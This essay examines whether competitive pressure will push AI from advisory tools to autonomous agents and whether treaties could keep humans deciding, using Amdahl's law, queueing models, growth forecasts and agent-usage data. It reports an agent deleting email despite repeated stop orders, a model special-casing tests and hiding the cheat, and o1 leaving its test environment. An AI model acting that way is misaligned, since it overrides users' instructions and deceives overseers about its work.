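# Competitive pressure to replace human decision-makers with AI agents, and whether treaties could keep AI advisory

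## What is the difference between an AI that advises and an AI that acts?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is an adviser, or *tool AI*, if it works out an answer or a plan and presents it to a person, who decides what to do and acts. An *AI agent* chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. A navigation app is a tool in this sense, while a self-driving car is an agent, even if both find their routes by the same calculation.

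The difference matters for safety because a person who must approve a plan can refuse a bad one. It also matters for competition because employing that person costs money and slows decisions. A company or army whose rivals let AI decide may feel forced to do the same, even if every rival would rather keep people in charge. These concerns motivate the idea of an international agreement that would limit AI to an *advisory role*, in which AI may recommend but a person must decide.

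### Karnofsky's two instruction sets

The distinction comes from a 2012 essay about whether donors should support the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute wanted any future superhuman AI to have goals compatible with human welfare. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012), co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, declined to recommend it. One of his objections was that its staff assumed a very capable AI must be an agent, when practically all existing software could run as a tool and usually did. *Tool AI*, a reference entry on LessWrong, the forum where the essay appeared, credits Holden Karnofsky with coining the term "tool AI".

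Karnofsky described each kind of system by a pair of instructions, in which A is an action, P is the quantity to maximise, and D is the available data.

- Tool: (1) calculate which A would maximise P, given D; (2) report the result in readable form, including what A is, what it would probably lead to along the way, and which other actions would also score well.
- Agent: (1) calculate which A would maximise P, given D; (2) execute A.

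Instruction 1 is the same for the tool and the agent, and it contains all of the intelligence, so the distinction doesn't depend on how intelligent a system is. A thermostat is an agent, though a very unintelligent one, because it switches the heating on without asking anyone. A program that designed a fusion reactor and only printed the drawings would be a tool.

Karnofsky's example was Google Maps. The program scores possible routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes it can change the settings, pick another route or ignore the map. Nothing in the program rewards getting the driver to obey, so, he argued, there is no reason to expect it to trick anyone. A self-driving car can make the same calculation, but it then takes the route itself. Along the way it also makes many smaller choices, such as when to brake and how far to turn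 the wheel. A passenger could not approve each of these, because the moment to brake would pass before they had read the request. Either a tool or an agent can therefore work for choosing a route, but an adviser is of little use for braking.

Some systems can either advise or act. IBM's Watson acted as an agent when it played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but its operators could have had it list its top candidate answers with a score beside each instead. Karnofsky considered this the normal case. Wherever programmers can separate the instruction that chooses an action from the one that executes it, they can leave out the second.

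If a tool is an agent without its last line, adding that line turns the tool into an agent, which is less comforting. Commenters made roughly this point when a reader reposted the passage as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*. A system administrator who commented under Karnofsky's essay described the change as ordinary work: you write something that answers a question, and once it answers reliably, you give it the power to do things with as little human input as possible.

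Karnofsky's own account allows for the same gradual shift from advising to acting. He had met the objection that a good adviser needs fresh data, and that collecting data is itself a kind of action. He answered that a tool could treat its data as fixed and recommend what to collect next. Over time, its operators could let it skip particular steps of human review, once experience had shown that those steps worked as intended. This is careful engineering, as he meant it to be, but it is also a way for an adviser to become an agent without anyone deciding that it should.

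Other people had told Karnofsky that teams in a race would choose agents anyway, to gain power quickly and get ahead of one another. In the fuller text that *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* preserves, he largely did not dispute this. He replied that a programmer who did so would be acting out of short-sighted greed and would be unlikely to apply the institute's safety theory either, so the right response was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. He did not say who would take those measures or how they would bind a rival in another country.

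### Bostrom's doubt

Two years later the philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the proposal in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI that far exceeds human ability. Bostrom sorted such systems into four types. An oracle, such as a pocket calculator in a very narrow domain, only answers questions. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next. A sovereign pursues long-range objectives on its own. Bostrom defines a tool as "a system not designed to exhibit goal-directed behaviour".

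Karnofsky's two instructions differ in what happens to the program's output, whereas Bostrom's definition depends on what happens inside the machine. Karnofsky thought that a program not instructed to carry out actions would also have no wants, but Bostrom was less sure.

Bostrom argues that ordinary software is fairly safe because its programmers understand the steps. For a problem that nobody knows how to solve, they would instead write down what counts as a solution and have the machine search for one. The search may return a solution that meets the written criterion in a way nobody intended, and someone may carry it out without understanding it. If the problem is hard enough, the machine also has to plan its own search, and a good plan might begin with getting more computing power or preventing interruptions. The machine then behaves like an agent even though its only job is to answer,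 and its builders have taken none of the precautions they would have taken for an agent. Bostrom concludes that it might be better to build an agent on purpose.

Grace, in notes on the same chapter, suggested a way round part of this problem. A program meant to help make paperclips could search for the plan that would yield the most paperclips if a person followed it, or for the words that would yield the most if a person heard them. Only the search for words favours persuasive output. The search for plans may still return a terrible one, and the user may not notice, but it doesn't favour plans that hide their faults.

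Bostrom's worry has held up better than Karnofsky's sharp distinction. In 2012 one could imagine a programmer keeping an AI from acting by leaving out a line of code. But the large language models behind today's chatbots are trained on vast amounts of text and practice tasks, and nobody writes their inner workings line by line. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that engineers therefore cannot get a docile tool just by wanting one, and that training for effectiveness tends to produce agent-like behaviour.

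OpenAI's o1 model got out of its test environment to fix a broken test, but the testers had given it a computer to operate, so it could already act. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a harder case for anyone who trusts AI advisers, because the defect was in the answer itself. When users wanted code that solved a general problem, the model sometimes wrote code that just returned the values the tests expected, and some users reported that it hid the cheat in other files. A person who receives such code as advice can refuse it, but that helps only if they spot the cheat first.

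An operator can still withhold the means to act from any model, however it was made. A model without a network connection, a bank login or control of a vehicle can only produce text.

### In, on and out of the loop

There are many arrangements between an AI that only makes suggestions and one that acts freely. Engineers, lawyers and soldiers usually name them by the person's role. With a *human in the loop*, the system acts only after a person approves. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a *human out of the loop*, the system acts and no person can intervene in time.

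A company that has to pay a supplier's €4,000 invoice might start with software that reads the invoice, checks it against the order and recommends payment to a clerk, who logs in to the bank and pays. The company then gives the software access to the bank, so that it fills in the transfer and waits for the clerk to press a button. The software still has an advisory role because the clerk approves the payment, but the clerk's share of the work has shrunk to a click. If the clerk later approves Friday's three hundred invoices with one click, the company still follows the rule that a person approves every payment formally, but hardly in practice.

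Now the company lets the software pay by itself. The software queues each transfer until five o'clock, and the clerk can check the queue and cancel transfers before then. This puts the clerk on the loop, because a payment now goes through if the clerk does nothing, whereas before it would have been blocked. If the company then switches to instant transfers, the clerk keeps the same screen, cancel button and job description, but is out of the loop because the money leaves within seconds of the invoice arriving.

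These arrangements are points on a scale, and speed alone can move a person from one to another. Companies also combine them, for instance by paying small invoices automatically and requiring a signature on large ones. Kennesaw State University's *Is Human In The Loop AI Doomed?* recommends deliberately moving people from "in the loop" to "on the loop", where they monitor the process as a whole and keep a kill switch, because approving every decision will not scale to fast, high-volume processes.

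Law also affects where a system falls between advising and acting. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, point out that legal rules already regularly, and often badly, influence whether a person stays in the loop, in uses ranging from lethal drones to cancer diagnosis. A treaty that kept AI advisory would be a new and very ambitious example of a long-established kind of rule.

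How a person keeps an AI system at its place on the scale from advising to acting matters as much as the place itself. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a user of the AI agent OpenClaw, told it to go through an email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until told. This had worked on a small test inbox. According to Yue's account, reproduced in Willison (2026), the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software shortens the record of a conversation to fit the model's limits, and the shortened record left out the instruction to wait. The screenshot described in Willison (2026) shows that Yue typed "Do not do that" at 6:01 p.m., then ordered the agent to stop at 6:02 and again, in capitals, at 6:03, while it kept running commands to clear out old mail.

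Yue's software was an adviser only because Yue had told it to be. It had permission to delete emails all along, and only one sentence in a conversation was meant to stop it from acting on its suggestions. Karnofsky's tool is safer because it has no instruction to carry out actions, and an email program with permission only to read would have been safer for the same reason.

### Where the treaty question comes from

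Grace led a weekly online reading group on Bostrom's book, and her post for the session on tool AIs is dated 30 December 2014 on LessWrong. In her own notes on the chapter, she called it an obvious problem that tools keep people as a component in all goal-directed behaviour. If people are "some combination of slow and rare compared to artificial intelligence", she wrote, there may be strong pressure to automate all decision-making, which means using agents.

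In the comments, one participant argued that tool AI does help with safety because it keeps people in the loop for ethically worrying uses. A reader asked for more explanation and quoted Grace's fifth note, which observes that people are slow and scarce. The reader also asked whether any solution would be better than trying to make and enforce "a treaty against moving from tool to agent". Neither the note nor the question is Bostrom's. A reply in the thread disputed Grace's premise, and the essayist Gwern Branwen later made a full economic argument on similar ground.

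The reader treats a treaty as the obvious way to keep AI advisory and asks for something better, which is fair, since there were few other candidates. But the reader also assumes that a treaty could define the line between a tool and an agent, and that states could enforce it even though crossing it may take only one changed permission on a computer in another country. Later proposals to ban autonomous general-purpose AI rest on the same assumptions.

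In 2014, AI agents were mostly hypothetical. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies recounts that by January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was predicting that the first of them might "join the workforce" that year. As of December 2026, the strongest public models work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

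## Why does a human decision-maker become the bottleneck?

Grace's 2014 note gave two reasons why people might lose their place in decisions: they are slow compared with machines, and there are few of them. Either can make the person who approves an AI's plans delay the rest of the work. A company with a single AI system has to wait for its reviewer, and one with a thousand systems can run out of reviewers even if each is quick.

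### Slow reviewers

The computer engineer Gene Amdahl presented the relevant rule, now called Amdahl's law, at a conference in 1967. Amdahl was asking how much a computer gains from extra processors, but the arithmetic fits any job in which one part gets faster and another doesn't. If a person accounts for a share h of the time a job takes, and machines make the rest s times faster, then

speed-up of the whole job = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

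If a job takes 60 minutes and a person spends 10 of them checking the result, h is one sixth. If AI does the other 50 minutes of work 100 times faster, that work takes half a minute and the whole job takes 10.5 minutes. The job is then only 5.7 times faster, and checking takes up 95% of it, although the reviewer works at the same speed as before. With an infinitely fast AI, the job would still take 10 minutes, so the speed-up can never exceed a factor of six.

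| Speed-up of the machine's part | Time with the reviewer | Reviewer's share | Time without the reviewer | Gain from removing the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 min | 17% | 50 min | 1.2 times |
| 2 times | 35 min | 29% | 25 min | 1.4 times |
| 10 times | 15 min | 67% | 5 min | 3 times |
| 100 times | 10.5 min | 95% | 30 seconds | 21 times |
| 1,000 times | 10.05 min | 99.5% | 3 seconds | 201 times |

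The last column shows the pressure. Before AI, a manager who dropped the check would have saved only 10 minutes in 60, and might well have thought it worth keeping. After AI speeds up the rest of the work a hundredfold, the check still takes 10 minutes, and a rival that skips it can finish 21 jobs, one after another, in the time this company needs for one. The reviewer's judgement may be as good as ever, but the check now takes up almost all the time spent on each job.

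AI companies are a good place to look for this effect because so much of their own work now runs on AI. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, applies Amdahl's law to them and cites an Anthropic figure that sessions with its Claude model are idle about 80% of the time, waiting for a person. If waiting takes up 80% of a session, an infinitely fast Claude would make the session only 1.25 times faster, whereas removing the wait would make it five times faster. The figure probably overstates what Anthropic loses, since an engineer can run several sessions at once, and a person who keeps Claude waiting may be working out the next task rather than approving the last one.

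A company can work around the delay of human review by running jobs in parallel, if it cares more about how many jobs it finishes in a day than about how long each one takes. The machine can start the next job while a reviewer checks the last, which works until the reviewers are busy all day.

### Too few reviewers

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, each agent takes 30 actions an hour, and a person needs one minute to check each action. Every hour the agents create 30,000 minutes of checking, or 500 hours, so the company needs 500 people who do nothing else. Because agents also work at night, the company needs 2,100 reviewers working 40 hours each to cover all 168 hours of the week, before allowing for holidays. It can add another thousand agents by paying for more computing time, but to check their actions it has to find and train another 2,100 people.

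Five hundred reviewers at a time are still too few for 1,000 agents, because work doesn't arrive evenly. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models an office where tasks queue for scarce human attention. One factor in the average wait is ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of time reviewers are busy, though the wait also depends on other things, such as how much tasks vary in length. This factor is 4 when reviewers are busy 80% of the time, 9 at 90%, and 99 at 99%. With 500 reviewers, ρ is 1 and the queue grows without limit, because they never have a quiet spell to catch up. The company must either pay people to be idle part of the time or put up with long waits.

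A long queue also changes how people check. Each minute spent on one item delays everything behind it, so in the model, the sensible policy when the queue is long is to let more low-risk items through unchecked and to spend less time even on the risky ones. Even careful reviewers therefore check items less thoroughly when they have the most to review.

In the same model, employers can't remove the human bottleneck by dropping the reviewer as long as the AI makes mistakes that take people a long time to repair. An AI-assisted task takes human time for review and, if an error gets through, for repair. Suppose a clerk takes 30 minutes to handle a case by hand. With AI, the clerk checks a draft in 5 minutes, but one draft in ten has a fault that the clerk misses and later spends four hours fixing. The average time falls slightly, to 29 minutes a case. But if cases arrive at random, at an average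 of three every two hours, the average wait before the clerk starts on a case rises from 45 minutes to about four and a half hours, because each long repair blocks the queue. Skipping the 5-minute check would save little time and let more faults through. The case for keeping the check weakens as the AI gets more reliable.

Companies check a small part of what their agents do. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic had roughly 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. If each agent needed 30 one-minute checks an hour, the work would occupy 15,000 reviewers. Instead, automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that people review about 0.0001% or less of all agent activity. People still set the overall direction of research and make the major decisions, such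 as whether to release a model.

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), a paper on software engineering with agents, recommends this kind of rationing, with people reviewing only work that is contested, exceeds the agent's authority, or carries serious risk. *Business Compromise Detection with Agentic AI and LLM-driven Knowledge Discovery* (2026) describes a system that already works this way. It decides routine cases itself, and a person reviews only some of the managed accounts, where a false alarm would do a real business the most damage.

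If only one action in a hundred goes to a person for approval, the employer needs five reviewers instead of 500. But the other ninety-nine go ahead without approval, and in those the AI is no longer an adviser. Rationing approval this way gives up most of what a treaty on advisory AI would require.

### Will better AI need less of people's time?

One might hope that as AI improves, people will have less and less to do until the bottleneck is too small to matter. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, argues that human effort doesn't fade out in this way. Liang treats a task as a series of E decisions, of which a fraction ν are novel, meaning that the AI can't predict what the person would want. Total human effort is then

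H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

where the three c terms are the effort per decision spent on checking the output, correcting errors and dividing the work into pieces. Better AI makes the sum in brackets smaller. But unless all four terms fall to zero, a task twice as large still takes about twice the human effort. In Liang's simulations, a more capable agent that could correct many of its own errors cut human effort from 0.84 to 0.36 units per decision, and the effort still rose in proportion to the task.

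There is some evidence that agents are coming to need less human input. Anthropic found that its coding agent, Claude Code, went from about 10 actions between human inputs to about 20 in six months. If the number of reviewers needed is proportional to the number of human inputs per action, this halves the number of people needed for each agent, so a company that doubles its agents needs as many people as before.

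Liang admits that the proportionality follows almost directly from the model's assumptions. At least two of them look fragile. The model assumes that checking takes a person's time, but software tests can check code, and proof-checking programs can check mathematics. It also assumes that the AI learns nothing during a task. If the AI learned what the person wanted quickly enough, the effort of instructing it could grow much more slowly than the task.

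The formula is still useful because it separates telling an AI what to do from approving what it does. A company that stops approving its agents' actions still needs people to decide what the agents should do. That can take a lot of thought, as it does in research, so the company may employ many people who never approve an action. A treaty requiring human approval would therefore protect a step that companies could otherwise eliminate while keeping their staff.

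### Gwern's case against tools

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* is the best-known argument that tools will lose to agents. Its economic half starts from Amdahl's law. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, improving the program can at most double the speed of those decisions. Gwern adds that an employer may replace the person with an AI that is worse in many respects if it is much cheaper or faster.

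Speed is one reason. Another is that people usually want a result, and advice is a step toward it. A driver asks Google Maps for a route in order to get somewhere. When YouTube went from predicting which video a user would watch next to choosing recommendations for their later effects, a researcher on the project called the change the site's largest single launch improvement in two years.

Chess shows that the human role can shrink without any rule against it. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program team up, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later they mostly picked among moves the program suggested. From around 2007, by Gwern's account, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, and people have since mostly limited themselves to preparing openings. Chess is a favourable example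 for Gwern's argument because it has fixed rules and a clear winner. Gwern accepts that law and fear of disaster can slow or stop the adoption of agents elsewhere, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

In the other half of the essay, Gwern makes the more surprising argument that agents will also be more intelligent than tools, because thinking well involves choosing what to look at, how long to compute, which data to learn from and what to try next. For example, suppose a program must find the temperature at which a material fails, between 0 and 1,000 degrees, to within one degree. If somebody gives it test results at random temperatures, it will need something like a thousand. If it picks the temperatures itself, it can try 500 first, then 250 or 750, and keep halving the range, which takes about ten tests.

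AlphaGo first learned Go by predicting the moves in records of human games. It then played against itself, which took it from professional level to beyond any human, partly because it could explore positions that never appeared in the records. A robot arm is even harder to train from a fixed set of data, because a recording of random movements contains hardly any successful grasps to learn from.

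Gwern also offers what the essay calls a trivial proof that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool. An agent can choose only to report, as a tool does, and can do better by acting when that helps. Because the agent's options include all of the tool's, its best option can't be worse than the tool's best option.

Gwern states two assumptions that the proof needs. The agent must have enough data to learn when not to act and, where acting does help, a long enough future to make up for losses from trying things out. The first is a strong assumption. Yue's email agent could have stopped at suggestions, but it didn't. The best possible agent may be at least as good as the best possible tool, but a company has to choose between the agents and tools it can buy, and the harm from one wrong action can outweigh the gains from many good ones.

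Gwern's argument about intelligence is also a weaker objection to a treaty than it seems, because most of the actions it describes happen inside a computer. AlphaGo can play itself millions of times and then show its preferred move to a person who decides whether to play it, which makes it an adviser in the terms used here. Even the program that tests materials could recommend each temperature to a technician, since approving ten of them would be little work. Keeping people in charge makes an AI less intelligent mainly when it has to learn from a great many actions in the outside world. The economic argument doesn't depend on that condition, and it is harder to answer.

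### Armstrong's shorter argument

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, reached a similar conclusion in *Tools want to become agents*. He considers a person who asks a very capable tool for the best plan to achieve some goal with the money, energy and influence available. The tool is itself one of the person's resources, and perhaps the most effective, so for almost any goal the best plan is to turn the tool into an agent that pursues that goal. This step might not be explicit in the plan. It could happen as a side effect, or the plan could have people consult the tool constantly and always do what it recommends.

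One commenter objected that a tool, by definition, does nothing by default, so telling it to make a million paperclips and stop rules out creating an agent that would carry on. The reply was that a tool can follow the instruction "suggest a plan and stop" exactly and still suggest a plan that makes it an agent. Another commenter wanted probabilities instead of "may" and "might". Armstrong conceded that the conclusion held in a toy example and that working out how far it applied to real systems would take much longer.

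The argument is more convincing without the superhuman planner. A consultant reviewing the 60-minute job above, after its hundredfold speed-up, would point out that the check takes 10 of the remaining 10.5 minutes and that no other change could save more than 30 seconds. An AI adviser with no wish for power would give the same advice, and on these figures it would be right. A person would still have to accept the advice, and a treaty could intervene at that point. But one participant asked how to keep people from making a tool more of an agent when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time", and Armstrong's argument suggests that the tool itself will recommend some of these changes.

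### Replies, and how they have aged

The participant who answered the treaty question in Grace's 2014 reading group rejected her premise. The participant wrote that people are slow at some things and fast at others, and that an AI built very differently from a brain might be slow at what people find easy. The participant also argued that early human-level systems would need vast supercomputers, so they would be neither cheap nor plentiful, and that people might rely on tool AI for only ten years or so, too short a time for long-term instability to matter.

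The scarcity of AI has turned out to be the weakest of these points. Training a leading model takes enormous computing power, but a company can then run many copies of it, and Anthropic's 30,000 agents are hard to reconcile with the idea that there would be only a few. The point about uneven speed has held up better. The system in *Business Compromise Detection with Agentic AI and LLM-driven Knowledge Discovery* takes nearly three minutes on average to review an account, mostly because it uses its software tools one after another.

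The reader's estimate that the advisory period would last ten years was roughly right. Its end would hardly matter if researchers had learned by now how to make agents reliably safe. But as Pistillo and colleagues point out, the leading companies still cannot guarantee that their agents pursue the goals their developers intend.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak, replying directly to Gwern, disagrees about where the intelligence comes from. He doesn't dispute that agents are useful or that people will build them, and he doesn't insist that a person must always be in the loop. But a model learns through trillions of tiny adjustments, and no developer could wait for it to act in the world and see a result before each one. Learning to predict a fixed body of text is much more efficient. On this view, a system like GPT-4 is an "intelligence forklift", a huge predictor that took about 99.9% of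 the computing, with a thin layer of further training that makes it a chatbot or an agent. Tools and agents then specialise, with the tool supplying most of the intelligence.

Barak's account explains how language models came to know so much before they could act. But it does little to ease the worry about competition, because if only a thin layer turns a predictor into an agent, adding that layer takes little effort. The distinction between predictors and agents has also become less clear. According to Pistillo and colleagues, AI agents now help generate and filter the data used to train the big predictors, and supply the reward signals in later training. Gwern expected that choosing what to learn from, among other actions, would make agents better thinkers.

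In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, described a different future, in which advanced AI is a collection of services, each good at a bounded task, with no single general agent behind them. Gwern's essay summarizes the economic claim as narrow tools winning despite the advantages of agency. Drexler has since clarified that he does not dismiss worries about agents. In a passage quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, he wrote that "their importance is assumed, not debated". The post also argues that anyone who can assemble a safe general system out of tools could probably use the same methods to build an unsafe agent.

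Bostrom argued that building a separate program for every task is difficult because there are too many tasks, and they change before anyone can finish. Companies have mostly built general-purpose systems instead. At Anthropic, Claude writes most of the code and designs some of the experiments. Drexler's picture of specialised systems still holds in a weaker form, since companies give different agents separate jobs, such as doing the work and monitoring it. But dividing the work among agents doesn't put a person back in charge of the decisions.

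In the most recent reply, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI is powerful but dispute how quickly it will change society. They argue that the pace will depend more on human and organisational change than on progress in AI itself. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to check and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

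Amdahl's law also applies when the slow step is something other than human approval. If a drug trial takes six years and a committee then takes a month to decide, abolishing the committee makes the process about 1.4% faster, and few people would accept the risk for that. So the pressure to remove human decision-makers is weak wherever another step is slower. It rises if the other steps speed up, as Kapoor and colleagues want some of them to. For instance, they ask what stands in the way of testing drugs by computer simulation.

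Their reply is least persuasive for the AI companies themselves, which have few older systems to work around and strong reasons to hurry. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company is handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems and that this is speeding up its work. The gap between checkable and open-ended tasks may be narrowing there too. Pistillo and colleagues describe a recent Anthropic project in which the agents designed every experiment and the only meaningful task left to a person was setting the direction. These companies also expect that an early lead could become permanent once AI helps to build its successors, so waiting an hour for a reviewer may harm them more than it would almost anyone else.

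## How much is gained by removing the human, and how far has it gone?

The 21-fold gain from skipping a ten-minute check applies to one task with convenient numbers. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), from the US research organisation RAND, estimates the gain for a whole economy by comparing two imagined futures from 2025 to 2045. In "Tool World", AI only assists people. In "Agent World", AI agents do any job at least as well as an average person, and companies can create more of them by buying more compute (computing hardware and processing time).

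### How RAND's growth model works

In slightly simplified notation, the two economies produce

Tool World: Y = K^α × (A × H)^(1 − α)

Agent World: Y = K^α × (A × (H + ωN))^(1 − α)

where Y is output, K is the stock of machines and buildings, A is the level of technology, H is the number of human workers and N is the number of AI agents. One agent does the work of ω people, with ω somewhere between 1 and 10, and α has its usual value in such models, 0.35. If a country with 100 million workers adds 100 million agents, each as productive as a person, its labour doubles and its output rises at once by 57%. Output then rises further as people reinvest part of the gain.

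In the model, the human workforce grows only as fast as the population, by 0.7% a year at first and 0.5% by 2045. The number of agents grows with spending on compute, which is between 0.3% and 10% of output, and compute gets 15% cheaper every year. More agents produce more output, which pays for more compute and therefore more agents. From some year between 2026 and 2030, agents can also replicate themselves, so their number can rise faster than the stock of hardware.

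Technology improves through research, and each advance makes the next one harder to find. In Tool World, AI makes a human researcher 1.1 to 1.9 times as productive. In Agent World, agents do research themselves, and each does the work of 1 to 20 human researchers.

Nobody knows the true value of most of these quantities, so Sytsma used the Monte Carlo method, running the model 1,000 times and drawing the unknown values at random from a plausible range each time. Both worlds started from the same 2025 economy in every run.

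| | Mean annual growth | Median annual growth | Mean size of economy in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

Agent World's economy grew faster than Tool World's by 3.8 percentage points a year on average and 2.6 at the median. By 2045 it was about 3.6 times as large on average, though the study elsewhere gives the ratio as three. Both ratios are higher than in a typical run because Agent World grew explosively in a few runs and ended up several orders of magnitude larger. Twenty years of growth at the average rates of 5.8% and 2.0% would make its economy about 2.1 times as large as Tool World's, and the median rates would give a ratio of only about 1.7.

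Tool World came out ahead in about 2% of runs, by roughly 0.1 percentage points a year. These runs had inefficient agents and little compute. Judging from the equations, this seems to happen because human researchers in Agent World don't get the boost that AI tools give researchers in Tool World, so research falls behind when there are very few agents. A real economy with agents could also keep its tools, so these runs are weak evidence that tools alone could do better.

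The gap depends most on how much compute one agent needs, followed by the share of output that society spends on compute and how good agents are at research. The study's highest value for compute per agent is a thousand times its lowest. Sytsma classes the values for compute per agent and research ability as highly speculative, with no direct evidence behind them.

The gains also appear to have a threshold. Where agents make up less than a quarter of researchers, growth barely improves. Where they make up more than 90%, the reported growth advantage by 2045 is more than 15 percentage points a year in one passage and more than 30 in another. Sytsma suggests that cautious, partial adoption might capture only a small part of the benefit. But no government in the model chooses how many agents to allow. The share depends on the model's random draws, and the draws that make agents cheap and highly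 capable produce both a high share and fast growth. A country that limited such agents to half of its researchers might do much better than countries do in the runs where agents reached only half because they were expensive.

### How much of the result is built in

Sytsma calls the gap unsurprising, since human population growth limits Tool World by definition and Agent World escapes that limit. A less obvious limit on Tool World is the assumption that its tools raise output only by speeding up research, when researchers start as 0.5% of the workforce. Under this assumption, a tool that lets a clerk answer twice as many letters adds nothing directly. Yet the study cites estimates that AI tools raise productivity by 14–60% across a range of occupations and tasks. If tools made every worker 30% more productive by 2045, Tool World would grow about one percentage point a year faster, compared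 with 0.2 points in the model.

The more generous assumptions are that agents are never worse than an average worker, can replace people completely, and cause no disasters. Sytsma acknowledges that current systems may perform worse than an average worker, and that studies of current AI often find that people and machines work best together. If that remained true, a shortage of people would slow Agent World too.

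The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of a treaty that keeps AI advisory, because the two worlds differ in what AI can do as well as in who decides. Tool World has only narrow, specialised AI, whereas Agent World has AI that matches or exceeds people at everything. A general AI that designed a new battery and left a person to decide whether to build it would be advisory, but it belongs to neither world. Requiring human approval of such a system's plans could reduce growth by far less than 3.8 points, though the size of the reduction can't be estimated from this model.

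Even on these terms, Sytsma finds that caution could be worthwhile. Tool World would need other benefits, such as safety, worth 1.2 to 2.8 times the economy's 2025 output to make up for the growth it gives up by 2045. That is a modest sum if the alternative carries a real chance of catastrophe. If the growth gap persisted after 2045, the range would be 2.4 to 7.7 times. The value of speed is more worrying, because starting self-replication a year earlier is worth about 60% of a year's output at the median, or roughly $1.4 trillion for each month gained in the United States.

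Other forecasts vary enormously. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* contrasts the forecasts of two leading economists. Daron Acemoglu projects a productivity gain of 0.71% over ten years, while Anton Korinek's scenarios reach growth of 18% a year. In a survey quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), economists asked to suppose extremely rapid AI progress by 2030 predicted annual growth of 3.5%, compared with 2.4% in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that some of them pointed out that electrification and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. That is a good reason to doubt the speed of Agent World, but forecasters have mostly underestimated AI so far.

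The pressure to replace people also depends on who receives the gain. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) describes three scenarios. In the strongest, the economy is about a third larger by 2030, but labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. Workers as a group earn what they would have earned without AI, and investors receive the whole gain. An employer may therefore gain a lot by replacing a human reviewer, even if most people would gain nothing.

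### What users already leave to agents

The best evidence of how people use agents now comes from the companies that run them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) covers millions of interactions with Claude Code and with software that customers built on Anthropic's models. One measure is how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The time exceeded by only one run in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell back somewhat. The median stayed at about 45 seconds.

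The increase was smooth, with no jump when a new model came out. Anthropic infers that better models were only part of the cause, and that users were probably also learning to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious work. If so, models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them.

At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the setting. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of runs compared with 5% for new users. These users were moving from approving each action (in the loop) to supervising and stepping in when needed (on the loop), at least while they kept watching.

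Anthropic treats the interruptions as a sign of active oversight, which is partly right. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). The next most common reason was that the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). People were mostly steering the work, and it's hard to tell from this how often they would have stopped something harmful.

In customers' own systems, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler, where the work is harder to follow. Anthropic considers these figures upper bounds because its classifier sometimes detected a person where there was none. However, only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible.

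Anthropic's later study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), looked at who makes the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished. Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it, such as which files to change. Claude took about 12 actions per instruction for users who knew their subject well, compared with five for novices. Expertise doesn't seem to lead people to make more of the detailed decisions themselves, which is a problem for anyone hoping that better-trained reviewers would keep AI advisory.

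### Automatic approval becomes the default

In August 2026 Anthropic stopped asking most Claude Code users to approve each action. From 14 August, new sessions on its individual and Team plans started in "auto mode", in which a second AI system checks each action and either allows or blocks it. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents the change as a gain in safety and output, and cites an experiment in which the automated check caught far more dangerous commands than people did. An update in October extended the default to most of the company's Claude apps.

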